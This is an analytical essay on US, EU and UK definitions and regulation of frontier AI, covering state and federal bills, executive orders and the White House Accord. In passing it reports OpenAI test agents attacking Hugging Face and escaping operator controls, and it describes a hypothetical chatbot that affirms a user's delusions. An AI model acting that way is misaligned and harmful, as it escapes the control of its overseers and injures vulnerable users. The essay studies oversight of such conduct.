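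California is a harder case. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have limited employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers, a use close to the first example in the open letter. He objected that the bill was too broad and overlapped with the new privacy rules. On the same day, he signed the law on companion chatbots. This sequence doesn't prove that he traded one bill for another, but a governor who has just signed a prominent AI safety law may find it easier to veto a different AI bill because critics can't accuse him of doing nothing about AI.

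These examples show that a legislature can pass laws on both frontier AI and the uses of AI, but not how many laws on uses it would have passed without the idea of frontier AI. A better test would count the hearings, staff and money devoted to each subject before and after 2023, and compare states that debated frontier bills with similar states that did not.

The strongest evidence for the charge comes from the EU, which can already enforce its rules on models but has postponed the duties for hiring tools and other high-risk systems until December 2027. The Commission's main reason for the delay was that technical standards for those systems were not ready, but the rules are still taking effect in the order critics feared.

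During the 2023 negotiations over the AI Act, the dispute over models also put the bill's protections for job applicants at risk. This was because the rules on models and the rules on uses were in a single bill, and had little to do with attention being drawn away from systems already in use.

### Separate laws and possible bargains

Maldonado replies to the critics that the two kinds of law belong in separate layers. Frontier laws deal with mass casualties or damage in the billions of dollars. They leave the protection of privacy and civil rights to other laws, which regulate how people use a system. She thinks that the laws should refer to each other where appropriate, but that adding every harm to the frontier category would turn it into a "catch-all".

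This reply is convincing as a description of good drafting. Testing a hiring tool for bias requires data on applicants, while testing whether a model can help with biological weapons requires specialists with security clearance. One agency could run both tests, but there is little reason to put them in the same rule. Separate rules also remove one source of confusion, because a company can't then claim that its frontier safety framework makes its hiring software fair.

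Having separate statutes for frontier risks and existing uses of AI is less reassuring politically, because both kinds of law need votes. Suppose a group of senators wants compulsory audits of frontier developers and is ten votes short. Another group offers its support if the bill also overrides state laws on AI. The first group might accept, since it would gain a national rule on the dangers it cares about most. Job applicants in Illinois could then lose the protection of their state's law in exchange for a federal law on biological weapons.

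A federal law that displaced only state rules on frontier models would leave the Illinois law in place. OpenAI made the same distinction between frontier rules and other state rules when it opposed SB 1047. A clause covering all state laws on "AI" would displace many more. In 2025, House Republicans tried to stop states from regulating AI at all, and Williams and Winters report that the proposal failed after opposition from lawmakers, campaigners and the public. That proposal did not offer strict frontier rules in exchange. A bill that did might divide the opponents, because some of them care mainly about catastrophic risks.

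The open letter's complaint about who took part is therefore more serious than its complaint about the agenda. If the only parties negotiating a federal frontier law are AI companies and people worried about catastrophe, none of them loses much when the law overrides a state's rules on hiring.

### A chatbot that harms a user

A frontier model is also a deployed system once a company puts it into a consumer product. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. Cases like this involve an existing product and a present harm, but the developer is one of the companies that frontier laws were written for.

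A company with $20 billion in annual revenue might train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and offer it as a chatbot. A man in a mental-health crisis might then talk to it every night for two months and be badly injured because it agreed with his delusions and discouraged him from seeing a doctor.

The company is a large frontier developer under California's SB 53, and the model is a frontier model, but the injury is not a catastrophic risk. The law reserves that term for certain kinds of incident, such as help with a biological weapon, that could each kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The company must publish a plan for catastrophic risks, but the plan does not have to mention users like this man.

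A fault that injures many people one at a time can do more damage than a catastrophe the law covers and still fall outside its definition. If the chatbot has 500 million users and seriously harms one in a million, it injures 500 people, ten times the law's threshold of 50. But the law counts the harm from a single incident, and the chatbot harms these people in 500 separate conversations.

European law might cover more, because its definition of systemic risk includes harm to public health and the Code of Practice covers harmful manipulation. It is less clear that a chatbot manipulates someone by agreeing too readily when nobody intended to influence that person.

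Defining systems by their use is also difficult here. The ban on chatbot therapy that Williams and Winters propose would cover a product sold as a therapist, but this company sells a general assistant, and the man started talking to it about his life. California's companion-chatbot law comes closer. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, requires their operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets injured people sue. The company might argue that its assistant is not a companion, and a court would have to consider both what the chatbot can do and how the company advertises it.

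California could instead add such injuries to the frontier law. A large developer already has staff who test its models and a system for reporting incidents, so testing how a model responds to distressed users would add little to its costs. But the change would protect only the customers of the largest companies. A start-up with $5 million in revenue could build a companion app with the same fault on another company's model and have no duties to its users under the frontier law.

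The companion-chatbot law would also cover the start-up and could require it to direct users to a crisis line. But probably only the developer could retrain the model to stop agreeing with delusions, and the developer might never learn of the injury. The cross-references that Maldonado recommends could help if, for example, they required operators to report serious injuries to the developer and the developer to investigate whether the model was at fault.

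## "Frontier developer" in American statutes and bills

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, was the first serious American attempt to put binding duties on the developers of frontier models. It would have applied to "covered models", defined as those whose training took more than 10^26 operations and used computing power costing more than $100 million at market prices. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have produced another covered model.

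Because a new model had to meet both conditions, the bill would have covered fewer models as computing became cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the hardware for 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, which was already below the cost threshold.

Before training, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. It could not have released the model if the risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost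 of the model's training compute, or up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he wrote that it could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, so strict standards would apply to even the most basic functions of a large model.

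The complaint about small models supports a wider law, while the complaint about basic functions supports a narrower one. The second complaint also does not account for the purpose of SB 1047, which was to prevent harms that a model's usual work does little to predict. A model that mostly writes recipes can still help someone attack a power grid.

### California's second attempt

The experts Newsom then consulted published their final report in June 2025. The report took no position on any particular bill. It treated the lack of reliable information about frontier models as the most urgent problem, which explains its emphasis on disclosure. One of its precedents was the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking was harmful long before admitting it publicly.

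The California report also discussed whom such rules should cover. It described compute as the most attractive measure of a model's cost, preferably combined with other tests. It cautioned against general measures of company size, such as number of employees, because a small company can build a powerful model.

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto. Its main definitions are:

- **Frontier model:** a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and other major changes.
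- **Frontier developer:** anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one, using that much computing power themselves.
- **Large frontier developer:** a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.
- **Catastrophic risk:** a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

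A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model does not become a frontier developer. The definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack that a model carries out alone, but apparently not one in which a criminal gang directs the model at every step.

SB 53 still defines what it covers by size, but it replaces the $100 million cost test with a revenue test. It also leaves out the small, specialised models that Newsom mentioned in his veto. The important change is that it does not require a company to prove anything about a model before releasing it.

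All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must inform the authorities within 24 hours. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Each violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.005 per cent of revenue, and the same company could be fined up to $600 million under the EU's rules.

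A company breaks the law if it departs from its own framework, so it has a reason to promise little. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of xAI, which complied by publishing a cursory, general framework. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he writes that California has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors usually provide.

### New York and Illinois

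New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law, and the original version was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. It also covered some models distilled from frontier models, which California's definition does not. It barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it, and the amendments of March 2026 replaced most of these provisions with California's approach.

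Illinois's SB 315, which the legislature passed in spring 2026, uses much the same definitions but adds independent audits. The table compares these laws with SB 1047. Its entries for penalties and deadlines in the newer laws follow the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

| | Who has the main duties | Ban on releasing dangerous models | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
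|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Yes | 72 hours | Yes | 10% of compute cost, then 30% |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Developers that spent over $100 million on compute | Yes | 72 hours | No | $10 million, then $30 million |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | No | 15 days | No | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, amended | As in SB 53 | No | 72 hours | No | $3 million for a repeat |
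| SB 315 | As in SB 53 | No | 72 hours | Yes | $3 million for a repeat |

Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and to follow generally accepted standards, but the AI company chooses and pays them. Bullock expects auditors to compete for customers by causing them the least trouble. He thinks the audit provisions are well designed but doubts that Illinois can supervise the audits, partly because SB 315 doesn't explicitly let any agency write detailed rules.

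Other states had several reasons to copy California. Its governor had signed SB 53 after vetoing a stricter bill, and most of the companies concerned already had to obey it, so a second state could adopt the same definitions at little extra cost to them. Hochul presented the RAISE Act as building on California's law and creating a common benchmark. Similar laws also weaken the case for federal preemption, which rests largely on the claim that companies face a patchwork of conflicting rules. In 2025 Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, acknowledged the concern about a patchwork and said "that's why we're coming together".

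Fiefia's own bill used California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. It died in the Utah Senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed" in February 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### The federal bill's tiers

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, says the draft's frontier provisions "borrow heavily" from the state laws. The two representatives then divided the draft into separate bills for different committees. The frontier provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced with four colleagues on 23 July.

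The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the 10^26 threshold but replaces California's revenue test with two higher tiers. Both tiers combine revenue with spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, and each adds to the duties of the tier below.

| Tier | Additional test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Reports on new models; reports of incidents |
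| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Safety framework, annual audit, registration, summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

A developer that earned $200 million and spent $1.5 billion on AI over the three years would be large under the federal bill but not in California. The reverse would be true of a developer that earned $700 million a year from other business and spent $800 million on AI over the same period. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, said the spending test would spare smaller innovators (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

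The bill would let a new under secretary of commerce for AI security raise, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds. Officials would have to consider improvements in algorithms, but if those improvements made a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations dangerous, only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

Federal definitions also cover hacking differently from California's. The July bill counts help with developing a "cyber weapon" as a catastrophic risk, which partly closes California's gap on attacks that people direct. It also counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whereas the state laws generally require actual harm, such as an injury.

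SB 53 might therefore not have required OpenAI to report its test agents' attack on Hugging Face, unless the agents' behaviour counted as dangerous deception of OpenAI. The federal bill would have given OpenAI 72 hours to report from the time it had good reason to believe an incident had occurred. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents only on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 23 July, ten days after the attack ended.

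After the attack, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor, sought new provisions on containing AI systems and a committee vote in September, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

### Auditors and verifiers

The June draft would have required every large frontier developer, as defined by the states' $500 million test, to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". The July bill requires this only of very large developers. For the middle tier, it requires a yearly audit of whether the company followed its own framework.

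If a company's framework calls for one short test of a model's knowledge of biology, an auditor could report full compliance once the company had run it. A verifier would have to consider whether one short test was enough.

Verifiers would report at least every six months and could examine unredacted records and interview staff. A company would have 14 days to explain how it would respond to any recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether the response was adequate. The Commerce Department could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

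Protection counts as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected loss would be $1 billion, and expected benefits of $5 billion would make the risk acceptable. The bill does not specify whose benefits count, so a company and its customers could receive most of them while other people bore the risk.

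Bullock's objection to the Illinois audits also applies to the federal middle tier, because its auditors would need no licence and the wording on their competence is similar to that in Illinois. The federal bill forbids auditors and developers to have a financial interest in each other and forbids audit fees that depend on the result. But an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

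Bullock also criticised the June draft because it might have let a company ignore its auditor's recommendations without penalty. The July bill punishes a company that fails to respond to the recommendations but does not directly require it to carry them out. It leaves the Commerce Department to specify when companies must take corrective action. His other main complaint was that the draft protected employees only if they reported violations of federal law, although a legal project can also be dangerous. The July bill does not protect whistleblowers.

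### The power to stop a model

The July bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could first issue a provisional order, without warning if the danger left no time for one, and later a final order lasting 90 days, which could be renewed only with new findings. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

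If a company received a provisional order on 1 March, it would have until 11 March to request a hearing. The secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request, by 10 April at the latest, and would bear the burden of justifying the order. The provisional order would lapse by 15 April unless a final order replaced it. The company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but it could ask a court to block the provisional order only on constitutional grounds.

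An order would also cover later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs, so the developer could not evade the order by distillation. It would have little effect on copies of an open-weight model that unrelated people had already downloaded, because it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them.

The FRONTIER Act would also make this power exclusive, so no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to forbid Anthropic to give foreigners access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from everyone. Bullock points out that the authorities had to improvise with legal powers not designed for AI, and that Anthropic received no due process. Under the Act,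 officials could presumably still use export controls for other reasons, so companies and the government might end up in court over the real reason for a restriction.

### Which state laws would survive

The June draft would have overridden, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It would have preserved general laws and rules on what happens after a model's release, but many laws are hard to classify as either overridden or preserved.

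Bullock expected courts to look at a law's effects as well as its wording. He cited *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court held that federal law overrode a Californian ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs. California called the ban a rule on sales, but it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which only the federal government could do. Similarly, if a company could comply with a state chatbot law only by retraining its model, a court might treat the law as a rule on development. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material.

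He called the draft's frontier rules the best federal proposal so far, but thought that preemption this broad made the whole package harmful. He would have accepted federal rules on transparency, audits and incidents that replaced only state rules on the same subjects.

Other critics rejected preemption more firmly. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to oppose it, predicting that technology companies would use it to get state laws struck down in court. The president of the AFL-CIO, a union federation, called any attempt to "tie the hands of states" in protecting workers unacceptable (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). The Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Two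 software and technology trade groups, BSA and ITI, supported the draft.

The July bill is close to the exchange Bullock wanted. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, all concerning catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI, so Illinois's ban on discriminatory use of AI in employment should survive. But the July bill has no expiry date, so states would lose their power in the three areas until Congress changed the law.

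The word "new" is also unclear. It could mean duties that states adopt after the federal law, which would leave SB 53 in force, or any duties beyond the federal ones. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, but a court would look first at the text. Because the three areas do not obviously include a ban on releasing dangerous models, a state might be able to pass a law like SB 1047 but not to require a safety report.

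### A federal floor

On 19 November Trahan proposed to turn the clause into "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. She had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Politico reported that her version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

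If the federal law set only a floor, a state could keep a larger fine or a shorter deadline, but the federal 72-hour deadline would presumably replace California's 15-day one. Other rules are harder to compare. If a state required audits of every large developer by any competent firm, while the federal law required licensed verifiers for only the biggest, it wouldn't be obvious which was more protective, and companies would probably ask the courts to decide.

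The technology industry wants a single set of rules, and a floor would not provide one. The trade group CCIA estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which depends on CCIA's assumption that companies would adopt AI faster. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of the cost of three similar laws that apply to a handful of frontier developers.

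The midterm elections of November 2026 changed the bill's prospects. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Frank Pallone, a Democrat, is expected to chair the Energy and Commerce Committee, which has the main responsibility for the bill, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote of the full House in December. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

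A Democratic House would not need Republican votes to pass a floor, meaning a federal law that lets stricter state rules stand. In the Senate, Democrats would normally need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. If President Trump vetoed the bill, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. A floor would not provide the "minimally burdensome national standard" that the White House asked for in March 2026. Trahan therefore has reason to keep Obernolte's support, even though House Democrats can now pass a bill without him.

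Some members of Congress want to go beyond disclosure and audits. On 10 November the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced a bill that would make developers submit certain models to the National Security Agency before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days to test a model, which could be extended by another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it if the government missed its deadline.

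## What governments did with the category after January 2025

On 20 January 2025, President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. Companies no longer had to report their largest training runs to the government, and the term "dual-use foundation model" lost most of its legal importance. Three days later, Trump signed a replacement order that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave officials 180 days to write an action plan (Federal Register, 2025).

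Governments kept the term "frontier AI" after the safety agenda that had made it official disappeared, but mostly in two narrower senses. Security officials used it for models whose abilities, especially in hacking, might threaten the country, while economy ministers used it for models they wanted domestic companies to build.

### Paris and the renamed institutes

The word "safety" was missing from the title of the next summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. France chaired it with India and gave much of the programme to jobs, culture, investment and AI in the public interest. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. British officials complained that it lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national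 security.

India named its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit. Companies there made new voluntary commitments on "frontier AI", which covered sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages. "Frontier" now referred more to the companies making the commitments than to any danger from their models.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute within days of the Paris summit. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's work changed less than one might expect from the new name, because the Bletchley scope paper had already left bias to other bodies. The institute kept testing the same companies' models, and ten months later it titled its first overview of the results the *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

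In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and accused earlier officials of using national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI too kept testing models. In May 2026, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models before release, and it had already renegotiated older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weakened or no safeguards so that testers can see what the underlying model can do.

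ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported that CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence after Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence". The word "frontier" stayed in use when "SI" replaced "AI". The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes the centre's guidance of 16 October as support for the "frontier SI industry".

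That guidance also shows how much of the safety agenda continued under the name of security. It sets out ten voluntary practices for accidents during training and testing in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and breaks its operator's controls. Participants at Bletchley had discussed much the same danger under the name "loss of control". The agencies advise companies to limit agents' network access to an approved list and to check that every barrier works before restarting them. OpenAI might have avoided the attack on Hugging Face in July if it had done both well.

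### "Frontier" in the action plan

Trump published his action plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet, describes it as a plan to find and remove "onerous regulations". But the plan also gave CAISI the job of evaluating frontier systems for national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The administration could oppose AI rules in general and still treat the strongest models as a special case.

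The plan also used "frontier" in other ways. Under a heading about free speech, it recommended that the government buy language models only from frontier developers that kept them free of "top-down ideological bias". The plan opened with a quotation from Trump about a new frontier of scientific discovery, close to Vannevar Bush's use of the word in 1945. It didn't need to define "frontier" for any of these uses because it placed no duties on developers.

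### The order of 2 June 2026

A definition became necessary after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that Anthropic first gave the model to selected partners so they could strengthen their defences. The White House then prepared an order on such models. A summary by the law firm Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, reports that officials postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because of fears that the order would make American companies less competitive.

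The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it more widely. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit on 2 June.

Section 3 of the order, which the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives in full, sets up the following process:

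1. Government agencies develop a classified test of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold for calling one a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still working on qualifies.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
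5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who use the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days for government testing back from a model's release to partners, although many summaries describe them as a period before public release. If a company planned to give a new model to several banks and electricity suppliers on 1 October, government testers could start work on 1 September. The public might have to wait until November or later, because the order sets no limit on how long the partners have the model to themselves.

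All of this is voluntary. The order adds that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits what officials can do under that section, but not their powers under other laws. Ten days later, the administration used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5.

### A classified test and a compute threshold

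Trump's June order comes closer than the state laws to what Anderljung and colleagues meant by frontier AI in 2023, because it defines the category by a dangerous ability. But the only ability it includes is hacking. Anderljung and colleagues had also worried about biological weapons and the evasion of human control, and Biden's order had covered both.

The federal order defines a covered frontier model by its hacking ability, so it selects different models from California's threshold of 10^26 operations. A general-purpose model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations is a frontier model in California, but it would not be a covered frontier model under the order if it were poor at hacking. A small model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations, perhaps by distillation, could be covered if it were good enough at breaking into computers. It would not need to be general-purpose, because the order refers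 only to "AI models". If a model could give expert help with a pathogen but had no special ability at hacking, California's definition would cover it if its training had used enough compute, and the federal one would not.

A company can calculate its training compute before training starts, but it can't run a secret test itself. It has to approach the government and may need staff with security clearances, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) advise clients of the law firm Skadden in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*. A developer that doesn't ask may never learn that its model would have qualified.

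Secrecy has advantages. Developers can't train a model to do well or badly on tasks they have never seen, and a published list of tasks might show attackers which weaknesses the NSA considers most serious. Officials can also change the threshold without waiting for Congress. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the NSA treats two companies alike, or whether it has moved the threshold to spare a favoured one.

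The wording doesn't make clear who sets that threshold. The agencies are to "determine" it together, but the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director. That could mean choosing the threshold or applying it to a model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both, and objects that nobody outside the agency could then catch its mistakes. The article proposes that government-funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the models, while officials keep the final decision. These centres already do secret work for the Defense Department and don't depend on money from AI developers. Another assessor would use up some of the 30 days, though, and the NSA would still control the standard unless the centres could review that too.

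The same article asks for published criteria for trusted partners, a request that seems easier to grant. Early access to a powerful hacking model is valuable to any security company, and without such criteria, firms left out cannot tell whether officials had a good reason for excluding them.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework. A White House official told Semafor that they finished on time. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing on 4 August. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) noted that the administration had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use or when testing would begin.

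The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained so on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in Lawfare, listed the models the framework covers among the things the public did not know. It is also unclear which companies joined. Attending a briefing does not commit a company to anything, and the White House named no participants when it confirmed that the framework was final. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way, so the five companies with CAISI agreements are the most likely members. A smaller developer that officials had not briefed would have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms.

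Conner calls the arrangement "de facto" licensing. The order doesn't create a licence in the strict sense, because companies don't need permission to release a model. But Levi and colleagues say that a company that refuses to take part could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting federal help with cybersecurity and becoming a trusted partner. Companies also learned from the Fable 5 case that officials could find another legal basis for stopping a release. Conner's description is reasonable for companies that sell heavily to the government, but less so for those that don't. Until officials publish the terms, it is hard to judge how freely companies joined.

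### The White House Accord

Almost four months after the June order, the administration turned from government testing to promises by companies. On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page document. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* gives its full title as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The executives were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting without signing. Microsoft and Amazon are nonetheless members of the Frontier Model Forum.

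The Accord commits each company to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep it from hacking into systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

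This list again includes biology and loss of control, which were missing from the June definition. The Accord also goes beyond dangerous abilities. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a general aim that the technology "behaves as intended".

The AI Responsibility Accord's commitments apply to companies "training and deploying frontier models", but it sets no compute threshold or test for which models qualify. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) points out that far more companies deploy such models than train them. For example, a bank deploys a frontier model if it runs its customer service on one built by another company. The word "and" suggests that the signatories meant only companies that do both. The accord has only six signatories and no penalties, so nobody has needed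 to settle whether it covers companies that only deploy the models.

Under the accord's text, each company monitors itself and hires its own auditor, and the only joint activity is regular meetings to agree on standards. The text does not provide for the companies to oversee one another, although Trump told reporters that they were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Crowell & Moring warns that even the meetings may cause legal trouble, because plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

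No agency supervises the Accord, and breaking it is not in itself an offence, but it could still have indirect legal effects. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that fails to keep a public promise. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) adds that such commitments can influence what courts regard as reasonable conduct, even by companies that did not sign. A victim of a cyberattack might argue that a careful developer would have hired an auditor, since six of its rivals had agreed to. It would be harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", the term the Accord uses.

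The companies met administration officials on 3 December and accepted some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. An auditor could start a month before the standards it would check against are agreed. The dates still improve on the original text, because an outsider will be able to see in January whether a company has named an auditor.

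On 4 October Trump had also announced a "Super Intelligence Force", whose leaders include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. It has 120 days, until about 1 February, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The Accord says it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but sets no date. The FRONTIER Act would make several of these steps compulsory.

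### Britain's missing law

Britain had promised a law of this kind before the United States had a federal bill. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party proposed binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July, which sets out a British government's programme, repeated the promise in weaker terms. In November Kyle said he intended to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding within a year and to give the institute more independence.

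The *Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to align with the Trump administration, and in June that Kyle was planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright. A broader bill needs agreement from more people, including the musicians, publishers and AI companies fighting over training data. By September 2026 the government had still not published a bill.

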